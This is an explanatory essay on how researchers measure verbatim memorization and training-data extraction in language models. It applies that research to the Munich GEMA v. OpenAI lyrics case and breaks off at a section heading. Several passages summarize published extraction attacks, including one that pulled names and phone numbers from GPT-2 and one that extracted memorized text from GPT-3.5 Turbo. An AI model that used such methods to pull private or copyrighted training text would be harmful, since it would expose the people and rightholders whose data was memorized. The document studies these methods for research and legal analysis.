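Around 2020, many researchers believed that large language models memorized very little, because the models predicted new text almost as well as the text they had trained on. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seemed to fit this picture. Its average penalty was only about 10% lower on training text than on other text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that the average concealed exceptions. (This is the study, published in 2021, that the Munich court cited on OpenAI's negligence.)

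The researchers had GPT-2 generate text in three ways, ranked the samples by six metrics and selected 100 from each of the 18 combinations of method and metric. These 1,800 samples included the more than 600 exact copies that OpenAI helped to confirm. In the best combination, 67% of the samples were exact copies. Some of the extracted texts, including people's names and phone numbers, appeared in only one training document. Larger versions of the model were more vulnerable to extraction than smaller ones.

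This approach examines whatever the model happens to produce. It can prove that a model has memorized something, but it reveals little about any particular text, because a poem that never appears in the samples may still be memorized. GEMA needed to know about nine particular songs, so its lawyers had to ask for them by name.

Carlini and colleagues also defined what they were looking for. A text s is extractable if there is some prompt c after which s is the most probable continuation of its length:

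s = arg max P(s′ | c), taken over all texts s′ as long as s

Read literally, the definition covers any text that a user tells the model to repeat. The researchers saw this problem and avoided it by using only short prompts. The same problem arises with OpenAI's 13-question puzzle.

Chatbots are harder to test because their later training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing a text, so the usual extraction methods get little out of them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) still extracted memorized text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the later training had made that text harder to reach without removing it. For comparison, they also had nine open models generate a billion tokens each and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens with the training data. In a longer run, GPT-Neo 6B, one of these models, produced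 more than 30 million different training passages at least that long.

### Completing a text from its opening

The most common test today is known as discoverable extraction. The tester cuts a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix and gives the model the prefix. The model continues it by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, as at temperature 0. The test succeeds if

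greedy continuation of the prefix = suffix

with every token correct. The prefix and the suffix usually have 50 tokens each. The test is cheap and gives the same result every time, and developers often report the success rate when they release a model.

The weakness of the standard test is that a single token can decide the result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of the suffix right. The correct next token was the second most probable, so the model chose a different one and the rest of the text diverged from the original. With the right token there, greedy decoding would have completed the whole suffix. When the researchers instead sampled each token from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities,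 the chance of an exact suffix was 16.2%. The passage therefore failed the standard test, although the model would reproduce it in about one of every six attempts with this sampling.

### The probability of a passage

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with the probability p that the model produces the suffix exactly. They calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the prefix and the suffix tokens before it.

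The tester can calculate p without generating thousands of answers. They run the prefix and the true suffix through the model once and multiply the probabilities of each correct token. The result depends on the decoding settings, such as the temperature, so the tester has to state them.

As before, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a chosen probability q of at least one success, a user needs

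n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

attempts. The researchers compared this measure with the greedy test on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in Pythia's training data. For a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the emails, while 9.04% were extractable with enough attempts. But if they counted only passages that were 99.9% certain to appear, it took about 170 attempts to match the greedy rate. The greedy test can thus understate what a persistent user gets and overstate what a casual user gets.

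Even a small p can be strong evidence of memorization, because p shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a 50-token suffix has a probability of only about 0.5% even when every token has a probability of 90%. The paper counts a suffix as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of 87.1% per token. A model rarely reaches that average over 50 tokens of text it has not memorized.

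Another variant counts every output within a set number of edits of the original. This suits altered lyrics better than an exact match, which would count a nearly perfect verse as a failure if one word changed. But it is harder to calculate, because a verse has an enormous number of slightly altered versions.

### Perplexity and entropy

Perplexity uses the same token probabilities but corrects for length. For a text of n tokens, it is

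perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A text with 99% per token has a perplexity of about 1.01, and one with 10% per token has a perplexity of 10. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a given position. It is −Σ p log p, summed over all the tokens that could come next, and it is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

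Both measures, which the court (LG München I) mentioned but did not need, rely on models predicting memorized text with very high confidence. But models also predict stock phrases and lists of consecutive numbers very confidently, so low perplexity alone is weak evidence of memorization. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for texts to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second language model did.

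Perplexity is also an average, so it can be low for a whole song even if the model can't reliably reproduce one of the verses. Suppose a lyric has 300 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 10% to each of the 60 tokens in one verse and 99% to each of the other 240. The perplexity of the whole lyric is only about 1.6, although the model would almost never get that verse right. A useful test of GEMA's songs would have to calculate perplexity separately for each verse and chorus.

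### Comparison with models and texts without the training

All these measures leave open how well a model would do on the text if it had never seen it. The most direct answer comes from training many models, some with the text and some without. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorization as the difference between the two groups. In the notation of *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), a later paper that restates the definition, it is

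mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)]

where S is a random selection of the training data that contains the text x, S′ is one that does not, A is the training procedure and L is the trained model's accuracy on x. The subtraction removes general knowledge and common phrases, which both groups of models get right. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, the experiments used 400 trained models. The texts with the highest scores tended to be unusual ones, such as passages in capital letters, tables and text in several languages.

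Training hundreds of copies of GPT-4 for a lawsuit would be impractical. The definition also requires care when applied to song lyrics. Removing one web page with "Atemlos" from the training data makes little difference if many others remain, so a tester would have to remove every copy to measure how well the model had memorized the song.

Testing the same model on different texts takes much less computation than changing the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Each prompt was 50 tokens from a passage. The model produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages, but the comparison with new passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of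 the apparent extractions were good prediction rather than memorization. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage whose text had probably been in the training data.

The same paper shows how a test without such a comparison can go wrong. One published method searches for an unusual prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and treats finding one shorter than the sentence as evidence of memorization. It works on a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that it works equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model they tested was trained.

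They turn the comparison into a formal test. The tester gives each text a score, such as its probability, and collects the scores of N comparable texts that the model never saw. For a suspected text s,

p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

GEMA could have used this method, scoring each song by the number of consecutive correct words. If its lawyers had asked ChatGPT the same questions about 19 songs released after the models' training and none had scored as high as "36 Grad", the p-value would have been 1/20, or 5%. With 99 songs it would have been 1%. A collecting society has plenty of new songs to choose from. The comparison would be imperfect, because a new song is rarely as well known as "Atemlos", but it would show how often ChatGPT produces the right words of a German song without having learned them.

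### Why a chorus can be exact and a verse invented

Multiplying token probabilities also explains much of what GEMA's screenshots show. A chorus of 25 German words is perhaps 40 tokens long, and a whole lyric may have 300. If every correct token has the same probability, the chances of an exact reproduction are as follows:

| Probability of each correct token | 40 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
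| 90% | 1.5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 67% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 74% |

A model that gets each token right with 99% probability will usually reproduce a 40-token chorus exactly but almost always make a mistake somewhere in the full lyric. On average, its first wrong token comes at about the 100th position. An exact chorus in a flawed lyric is therefore what to expect from a model that has memorized the whole song well but not perfectly.

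After a mistake, the model may return to the true lyric within a few words, or it may invent several lines that fit the wrong word better.

A verse that is wrong from the first line suggests that the model gave the correct tokens lower probabilities. In a first line of eight tokens, the chance of a mistake is about 8% if each correct token has a probability of 99%, and 94% if each has a probability of 70%. A model plausibly memorizes most verses less well than choruses, since a chorus occurs several times in each copy of the lyrics and people quote it more often.

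A model can reproduce a verse less reliably than a chorus and still have memorized it by researchers' standards. If the probability of each correct token is 99.9% in a 40-token chorus and 90% in a 60-token verse, the chorus will be exact in 96% of chats and the verse in only about 0.2%. Nearly every screenshot will then show a perfect chorus with a faulty verse. Yet 90% per token is above the average that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues require for extraction. The invented verse of "36 Grad" may be such a case.

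### The dispute over decoding

GEMA blamed the errors on random decoding, whereas OpenAI denied that any separate decoding step follows the model. GEMA described a trained model as a fixed mathematical function that always gives the same probabilities for the same input, and argued that OpenAI could switch off the randomness at any time. GEMA also used this argument to hold OpenAI responsible for distorting the songs, saying the company had knowingly accepted that its settings would alter them.

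OpenAI replied that the parameters do not stay fixed, because it adjusts them repeatedly after the main training, and that nobody can know an answer before the model has generated it step by step. These adjustments do not contradict GEMA's description, because each version of the model is fixed while it answers a question. But chats from different months may come from slightly different versions, which makes repeat tests harder to interpret.

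GEMA was wrong, however, to treat randomness as the only source of errors. In the Pythia example, greedy decoding departed from the memorized text even though it involves no randomness, while random selection reproduced the text in about one attempt in six. Switching off the randomness in ChatGPT might have corrected some of the lyrics and made others worse. The court found that the models had memorized the songs without settling whether randomness caused all the errors, and it considered the exact mechanism irrelevant to whether there was a copy.

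Token probabilities could have settled whether the models had memorized the lyrics. OpenAI has the models, so it could have run each lyric through them after GEMA's question and recorded the probability of every correct token. Where ChatGPT invented a verse, the results might have looked like one of these.

| Probabilities of the true words | Likely explanation of the invented verse |
|---|---|
| Close to 100% throughout | A rare accident in decoding, as GEMA argued |
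| High except at one or two positions, where another word is more probable | The model had memorized most of the verse but tends to leave it at those points |
| Low from the first line, with many other words about as probable | The model had not memorized the verse, or GEMA's question did not lead to it |

A tester could separate the two explanations in the last row by adding the first line of the verse to the prompt. If the probabilities of the remaining lines jumped to nearly 100%, the model had memorized the verse but could not produce its beginning from the title alone. If they stayed low, the test would show no sign that the model had learned the verse. GEMA's prompts could not distinguish the two explanations because they never included any of the lyrics.

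### What repeated attempts prove

OpenAI complained that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times, which does raise the chance of an exact match. If ChatGPT gives a chorus exactly in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one exact chorus is 64% in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 95% in 59. But if a model had never learned the chorus of "36 Grad" and had the generous chance of one in 10 billion estimated earlier, 20 attempts would raise it only to one in 500 million. An exact chorus is therefore evidence of memorization even after many tries. Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. With 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the emails Pythia had trained on had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails from a collection it had not trained on.

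The number of attempts matters much more for claims about ordinary use. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose that a text should count as "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. Some of the book passages they tested pass the comparison but are so improbable that a user would need more than 10²¹ attempts to see them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues likewise separate scientific evidence from practical risk, which they suggest may be small for a work that takes thousands of prompts to reproduce once.

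GEMA's songs are clearly not in that extreme category, since the lawyers obtained their answers in ordinary chats. But one screenshot per song is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics. Even if ChatGPT had produced every chorus on the first attempt, a single success would rule out only rates below 5% for that song, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty successes in 20 attempts would rule out rates below 86%. The repeat tests may allow such a calculation.

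### Completing texts that were removed from training

One line of research seems to challenge the whole method. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch, and the new models still completed about 40% of them.

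This happened mostly because the filter removed only exact copies, leaving near-duplicates and shorter overlapping pieces in the data. Other sequences followed simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the particular text. When the researchers also removed approximate matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set up the same experiment with another model, notes that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

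Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately train a model on overlapping fragments of a text so that it completes the text, even though no long stretch of it appears in the training data. Their results suggest that an output alone may not prove that a company trained on a particular document. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are effectively training data, so completing a text after training on them is still memorization.

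The warning matters less in the Munich case because both sides agreed that all nine lyrics were in the training data. GEMA had to show that the models retained the lyrics, but it did not have to infer from the outputs that they were trained on them. It does not matter whether the models learned the lyrics from one website or from 50 slightly different copies. Predictability remains a concern mainly for the short passage from "Männer".

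### How GEMA's test scores

| Measure | What it requires | What the judgment reports |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | The opening of each passage as a prompt, no randomness, an exact match | Questions with only the title, random decoding, partial matches |
| Probabilistic extraction | Token probabilities, or successes and failures over many attempts | One chat per song and further chats without counts |
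| Perplexity | Token probabilities, ideally for each verse | No probabilities |
| Comparison with unseen text | The same questions about songs outside the training data | No such songs |
| Comparison with a model trained without the text | A second model trained without any copy of the lyrics | No such model |

GEMA's test does not meet the full requirements of any of these measures, but some of the differences make its positive results more convincing. The standard test supplies 50 tokens of the original, which identify the passage the model has to continue. GEMA supplied only a title, and the chatbot it questioned had been trained by OpenAI to avoid repeating its training data. Reproducing a text under these conditions is stronger evidence of memorization than reproducing it in a standard test, but failing to reproduce it is weaker evidence that the model had not memorized it. The exact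 choruses are therefore better evidence of what the models contained than the invented verses are of what they lacked.

GEMA's questions were also too short to leak more than the few words of a title. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes a study of copyrighted books, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose prompts contained detailed plot summaries of the passages in question. The study counted any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts per passage. A capable model could produce many such matches by rearranging names and phrases from the summary. Cooper wrote the note after people considering lawsuits asked about using the study as evidence.

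GEMA's test is weaker on length. Cooper equates the usual minimum of 50 tokens with about 37 English words, more than the 25 that Cooper and Grimmelmann reported for one collection. By Cooper's figure of 37, only the passage from "Über den Wolken" is clearly long enough, and the one from "Männer" is clearly too short. German usually takes more tokens per word than English, so "Es schneit" may reach 50 tokens and "36 Grad" may come close.

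The 50-token minimum is a convention for large automated searches, which compare so much output with so much text that some short matches will occur by coincidence. GEMA's lawyers asked for a specific chorus and compared the answer with that chorus, so a coincidental match was far less likely. A somewhat shorter match can therefore be convincing, provided that the same questions do not produce similar matches for songs the model never saw. Checking this would have required only a list of new songs and a few hours of chats, and it would have done most to strengthen the evidence for "Männer".

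## Why text that appears many times in training is memorized

GEMA and OpenAI both accepted repetition as an explanation for why a model memorizes a chorus but not most of its other training text. In a January 2024 post replying to *The New York Times*, OpenAI wrote that memorization is more common when content appears more than once in the training data, for example when "pieces of it appear on lots of different public websites." OpenAI published the post about four months before it released GPT-4o, so by then it knew which texts were most at risk of being memorized. The Munich court did not cite the post when it found OpenAI negligent.

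LG München I said only that researchers presume (*vermutet*) that memorization comes mainly from repetition, and it cited a study of models that write program code.

### What each copy does to the parameters

The training penalty, or loss, for a text x of n tokens is

loss(x) = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

summed over all n tokens. Training aims to lower the total over the whole collection. A text that occurs c(x) times counts c(x) times in that total:

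total loss = Σ c(x) × loss(x)

where the sum runs over all the different texts. A lyric that appears on 200 web pages therefore has the same weight as 200 equally long lyrics that appear once each.

The training program lowers the total in small steps. In each step, it takes a batch of texts and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. This set of numbers is the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a short distance in the opposite direction:

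new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

where η is the step size. For the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, the gradient has a simple form. If the correct token has the probability P, the step pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − P. It pushes the score of every other token down in proportion to that token's own probability. The push is therefore strong while the model is wrong and fades as the model becomes right.

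We again use the invented sentence about the baker's dog and assume that "piano" starts with a probability of 0.01% after "under the blue", that each copy of the sentence raises the score of "piano" by exactly 1 − P, and that no other text interferes. The last column shows the chance of getting 40 tokens in a row right if each has the same probability as "piano".

| Copies seen | Probability of "piano" | Chance of 40 such tokens in a row |
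|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1.5% | Practically zero |
| 10 | 52% | Practically zero |
| 20 | 91% | 2% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 64% |

The step size here is arbitrary, so the numbers of copies don't apply to a real model. The order of events is more realistic. The model first learns to favour the right word at each position, but it can produce the whole passage only much later, because the small remaining chance of error at each word compounds over the passage.

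In a real model, no parameter is used only for "piano". One training step on the sentence changes a huge number of parameters by tiny amounts. Some of these changes also help the model predict other texts, since dogs often sleep and a noun often follows "the blue". Millions of other sentences reinforce these general patterns, so they survive. The change that favours "piano" at this point in the sentence helps with almost nothing else. Training weakens it whenever a later text continues "under the blue" with another word. Training on another copy of the sentence before the change has faded strengthens it again.

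Repetition can also make lyrics more likely after a short prompt, because it increases their share of the text that follows that prompt in the training data. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. If "under the blue" occurs 100 times and "piano" follows 30 times, the ideal probability of "piano" is 30%. A long opening that occurs in only one song has only one continuation, so the ideal probability of the next word is 100% even if the training data contain a single copy. A title narrows down the next word much less. "36 Grad", for example, means "36 degrees" and can also occur in a weather report.

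Lyrics websites usually print the title directly above the words, often with a label such as "lyrics". GEMA's question "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" resembles such a heading. Each additional lyrics page probably strengthens the model's association between the heading and the lyrics below it. That would explain how a short question could elicit the lyrics without the long opening that researchers normally supply. It may also help explain why ChatGPT gave the chorus of "36 Grad", which starts with the title, but invented the verse.

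### Repeated text on the web

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reported one of the first large counts of repeated text in web collections. It searched four English datasets for identical passages of at least 50 tokens. Such passages made up 7.18% of all tokens in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and 19.4% in RealNews, a collection of news articles, even though the creators of both datasets had already tried to remove duplicates.

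One 61-word passage of garbled wedding advice occurs 61,036 times in C4. In the news datasets, many near-copies arose because several websites carried the same article, much as several lyrics sites carry the same song. When a model trained on C4 generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens belonged to memorized passages. Removing the repeats from the training data cut that share to about a tenth.

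Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how regurgitation depends on the number of copies. They had models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters write large amounts of text without a prompt, and counted how often passages of 100 characters from the training data turned up. A passage with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the rate grows as a power of the number of copies, then

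10ᵃ = 1,000, so a = 3

and doubling the copies makes regurgitation about eight times as frequent. This exponent is only a rough average for low numbers of copies.

When a text occurred twice as often in training, the models produced it much more than twice as often, and the researchers could not say why. Part of the reason is probably that the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied, so a moderate gain for each word becomes an enormous gain for the passage, as in the example of the piano. The models still produced even the most repeated passages less often than these occurred in the training data.

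Kandpal and colleagues also found more regurgitation when decoding favoured the most probable tokens. Doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled regurgitation, regardless of how many copies of a passage the data contained. The usual methods of detecting memorized text, which compare the model's perplexity with a measure of how easy the text is, did little better than guessing on passages that occurred only once, even when a model produced them. The perplexity test that the Munich court mentioned therefore works best on the texts that are easiest to extract.

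### Repetition, model size and prompt length

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) prompted models with the openings of training passages, because text that a model writes without a prompt reveals only part of what it has memorized. The study used the GPT-Neo family, four open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. Its sample of roughly 500,000 passages was chosen so that highly repeated and long passages were well represented. A passage counted as extractable if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly with greedy decoding.

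Model size, repetition and prompt length each had a similar effect. The share of extractable passages rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of each one:

share ≈ a + b × log(number of copies)

and likewise for the other two. Each doubling therefore added about the same number of percentage points.

| Factor | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 125 million to 6 billion parameters | Ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points |
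| Copies in the training data | 2 to about 900 | Extraction was rare with a few copies and common with hundreds |
| Length of the prompt | 50 to 450 tokens | The share rose from 33% to 65% for the largest model |

With a prompt of 150 tokens, for example, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times.

To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, whose training data did not come from the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 got right were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of a few tokens, so good guessing explains only a small part of the result.

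A model may be able to complete a passage when prompted with the preceding 450 tokens but not when prompted with only 50. Lyrics that a model reproduces from the song's title alone are therefore probably among the texts it has memorized best.

### GEMA's figure of 1%

GEMA argued in court that an injunction would be proportionate because memorization was not a minor phenomenon and affected at least 1% of the training data. The judgment gives no source for this figure, but the 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues reports the same one for GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. The paper's derivation shows what such a figure can mean, whether or not GEMA took it from there.

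For this estimate, the researchers drew 100,000 passages from the Pile at random, without favouring repeated ones. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, GPT-J completed the last 50 exactly in 7% of cases. The largest GPT-2 model, which served as a baseline because it was not trained on the Pile, did so in 2%. The gap was smaller for shorter prompts. From these results, the researchers estimated that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 could not.

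The 1% figure is a cautious estimate for GPT-J, but there is little support for applying it to GPT-4 or GPT-4o. One percent of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes of text, although much of that consists of repeats. The same paper tested the OPT models, whose training data overlapped heavily with the Pile but contained fewer duplicates. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters had memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to the removal of duplicates or to other differences in the data. Since the share varies this much between two families of models, it cannot be assumed to hold for a third.

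The figure is also easy to confuse with the 1% that Lee and colleagues reported, which is a share of a model's output, not of its training data. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to memorize a particular famous song, which surely appears on the web more often than an average passage.

OpenAI's description of regurgitation as a "rare bug" is also consistent with GEMA's figure. A model may be able to reproduce gigabytes of text that users almost never see, because they don't type in 950 tokens of the original. For the songs in this case, however, the title was enough to make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics.

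### Experiments with a controlled number of copies

The early studies observed models trained on whatever the web contained, which makes it hard to tell whether repetition itself causes memorization. A passage that occurs 500 times may be a software licence or a navigation menu, and a model may reproduce it partly because it is simple.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing at random how often each text would appear. They removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts, so that the counts would be accurate, then inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and test questions into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, each with a matching model trained without the insertions. Because the number of copies was random, differences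 in simplicity between the texts cannot explain the results.

More copies led to more memorization, but the number needed depended on how memorization was measured. For Wikipedia passages in the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies made the text measurably more probable, but exact continuations became more frequent only at 16 copies, as the loss formula would suggest. In the biographies, 16 copies were enough for testers who already knew most of the other details to get a missing one from the same model almost every time. Testers succeeded much less often when they knew only the person's name.

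With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, so memorization depends partly on a text's share of the training data. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same share as 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the amount of training data for Llama 3, a commercial model from Meta. But the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter one at every number of copies, and commercial models can be much larger than either. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or its training data, so outsiders cannot calculate how many copies of a song GPT-4 needed to memorize it.

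A larger collection dilutes a text only if the number of copies stays the same. *Hubble* held that number fixed by design. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) studied artificial languages in which common strings occurred more often as the training data grew. More data made the models better at reciting those strings, but it did not necessarily increase memorization by measures that subtract what a model can predict from general patterns. Song lyrics probably behave more like these strings than like the texts in *Hubble*, because a larger web crawl also collects more lyrics pages.

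Wei and colleagues also trained six small models in which the copies appeared during only part of the training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts. Versions saved during training show that models can learn such texts and then lose them when no more copies follow. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread evenly. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on the training process, notes that early experiments found no effect of order but later work with better methods did.

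This forgetting explains why the number of websites matters. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the copies of a song from many websites are scattered throughout training. Some of them are likely to come near the end, when little training remains to make the model forget the text, whereas a single copy would come that late only by chance.

Evidence from commercial models supports the same conclusion but is weaker, because outsiders cannot count the copies in their training data. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) tested several of these models on articles from *The New York Times*. Passages that occur frequently were easier to extract, while the rest of the articles remained difficult. The models had memorized the articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit significantly better than a sample of its other articles. GEMA also chose the nine songs in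 its case, so they too may be memorized better than its other songs.

### Why song lyrics are likely candidates

None of these experiments counted copies of song lyrics, and the large ones used mainly English text. Applying their results to nine German songs requires several inferences, some much safer than others.

The safest conclusion is that the lyrics appeared on more than one website. OpenAI told the court that people could read all nine lyrics online for free, and that each had come from a website that did not bar the crawler of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. GEMA disputed that the rightholders had agreed to this, but it did not deny that there were copies. It examined the copies OpenAI named and found notices against data mining on most of the websites. Both sides were arguing about permission, so neither had a reason to count the copies. No count for OpenAI's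 training data is public.

An outsider could count how often a line from each song appears in an open web collection. C4 would be a poor choice because its pages are mainly in English. Even a good German collection would give only an estimate of how often the lyrics appeared in training, because OpenAI selected its own data and may have trained on some sources more than once.

Copies of the same lyrics on different websites can differ because the people who type them out punctuate and spell differently. ChatGPT spelled the last word of the "Es schneit" chorus three different ways in one answer. A model that had learned from several transcriptions would be expected to do this, although random choice between common spellings could also produce it. Where transcriptions differ slightly, the model splits the probability between the variants, but all the versions reinforce the words they share.

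Many lyrics pages print the chorus two or three times, but these repeats probably contribute much less to memorization than copies on separate pages. A model can predict the second chorus by copying the first, which is already part of its input. If the correct word then has a probability of 95%, training raises its score in proportion to the remaining 0.05, compared with 0.7 for a word with a probability of 30%.

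Quotations are likely to matter more, because articles, forum posts and party invitations quote a chorus far more often than a second verse. If the relationship Kandpal and colleagues measured also held for songs, a model would generate a chorus about eight times as often as a verse with half as many copies in the training data. That could explain why a model would reproduce a chorus exactly but invent the verse, but nobody has published the counts needed to confirm it.

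Rhyme and metre also make lyrics easier to predict, because they narrow the choice of words. The court described the chorus of "36 Grad" as four lines of 8 to 10 syllables in rhyming pairs, and the first verse of "Über den Wolken" as eight lines with a regular four-beat metre. Suppose 1,000 words would make sense at the end of a line, all equally likely, but only 20 of them rhyme with the line before. A model that has learned to rhyme can raise the probability of the right word from 0.1% to 5% without knowing the song. In the piano example, the same gain would take about four copies.

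Some indirect evidence supports this idea. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compared passages of different structural complexity in models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. When passages had only a few copies, models of all sizes memorized the simpler ones more often. With more copies, this difference shrank in large models, while small models memorized the complex passages slightly more often. The measure of complexity was geometric and did not consider rhyme, so it is only a guess that lyrics count as simple in this sense. Rhyme can also lead a model to produce a wrong line, because a wrong line can rhyme as well as the correct one.

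A text's fame probably has little effect on memorization by itself, even though other texts discuss famous works more. *Hubble* included passages from popular and unpopular books in the training data, with the same numbers of copies. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference in how well it memorized the two groups, and the larger model showed only a slight one. If the same holds for songs, "Atemlos" was easy to memorize mainly because so many pages contain its words, and articles about the song or its singer contributed little.

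### Rare texts that models memorize and common ones they do not

Repetition strongly affects what a model memorizes, but it isn't the only factor. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J had memorized some passages that were rare in its training data. Most of these passages were easy to complete.

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* examines a typical case in which a model exactly continued a list of medical abbreviations and their full names, although this sequence occurred only once in its training data. The paper calls this an illusion created by the test, because the abbreviations follow a standard pattern and a model can learn what each one means from other pages. Comparison with a model trained without the sequence can confirm this. *Position* likewise reports that apparent memorization after a single exposure often comes from templates or frequent patterns, and that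 true word-for-word memorization takes substantial repetition.

A model cannot produce the first verse of "Über den Wolken" word for word from general knowledge. An exact reproduction of this length therefore suggests that the words appeared repeatedly in the training data, although nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

Some passages occur thousands of times and still fail the test. Carlini and colleagues looked at examples and found that GPT-J had completed many of them correctly except for unimportant characters. In such cases the model has learned the passage, but the test is too strict to detect it. A court is unlikely to be so strict. The Munich judges disregarded the changed punctuation in "Es schneit", which would have failed a test for exact tokens.

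Other exceptions are harder to dismiss. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracks memorization as the Pythia models train. One of its two comparison groups consists of passages that occur more than five times in the training data but that the finished model cannot continue exactly for 32 tokens.

In the T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a text, more copies did not always mean more memorization. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were more likely to be memorized than passages with 159 to 196, but the first group consisted largely of blank space, which is easy to predict. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has memorized a particular text.

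In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) note that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research. They use such findings to argue that some signs of memorization merely reflect lawful generalization or "high-frequency content". This legal warning makes sense for stock phrases and perhaps for the four similar lines of "Männer", but it is less convincing for a whole chorus. A well-known chorus appears often because people keep copying one particular work, and that does not make it a general pattern of the language.

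*Hubble*, which appeared a month before the judgment, shows through random assignment that adding copies of a text to the training data causes more memorization, so the court's word "presumed" is too cautious as a description of the research. The word is accurate for the nine songs, because nobody has shown how often each of them occurred in OpenAI's data. The court did not need to know this to find that the models had memorized the lyrics.

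OpenAI could test whether repetition explains the result by counting how often the chorus and the first verse of "36 Grad" occur in its training data. If the chorus is many times more common, repetition would explain why ChatGPT got it right but invented the verse. If the two are equally common, the difference must have another cause, such as the verse not starting with the song's title.

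## Tests of lyrics and other well-known texts on other models

If repetition on the web made GEMA's nine songs easy to memorize, other models should be able to reproduce other popular songs. Several research groups have asked chatbots for lyrics and poems, using prompts worded almost the same as those of GEMA's lawyers. None of their tests includes German songs, but two cover GPT-4o, one of the two models in the Munich case.

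### Popular songs in four languages

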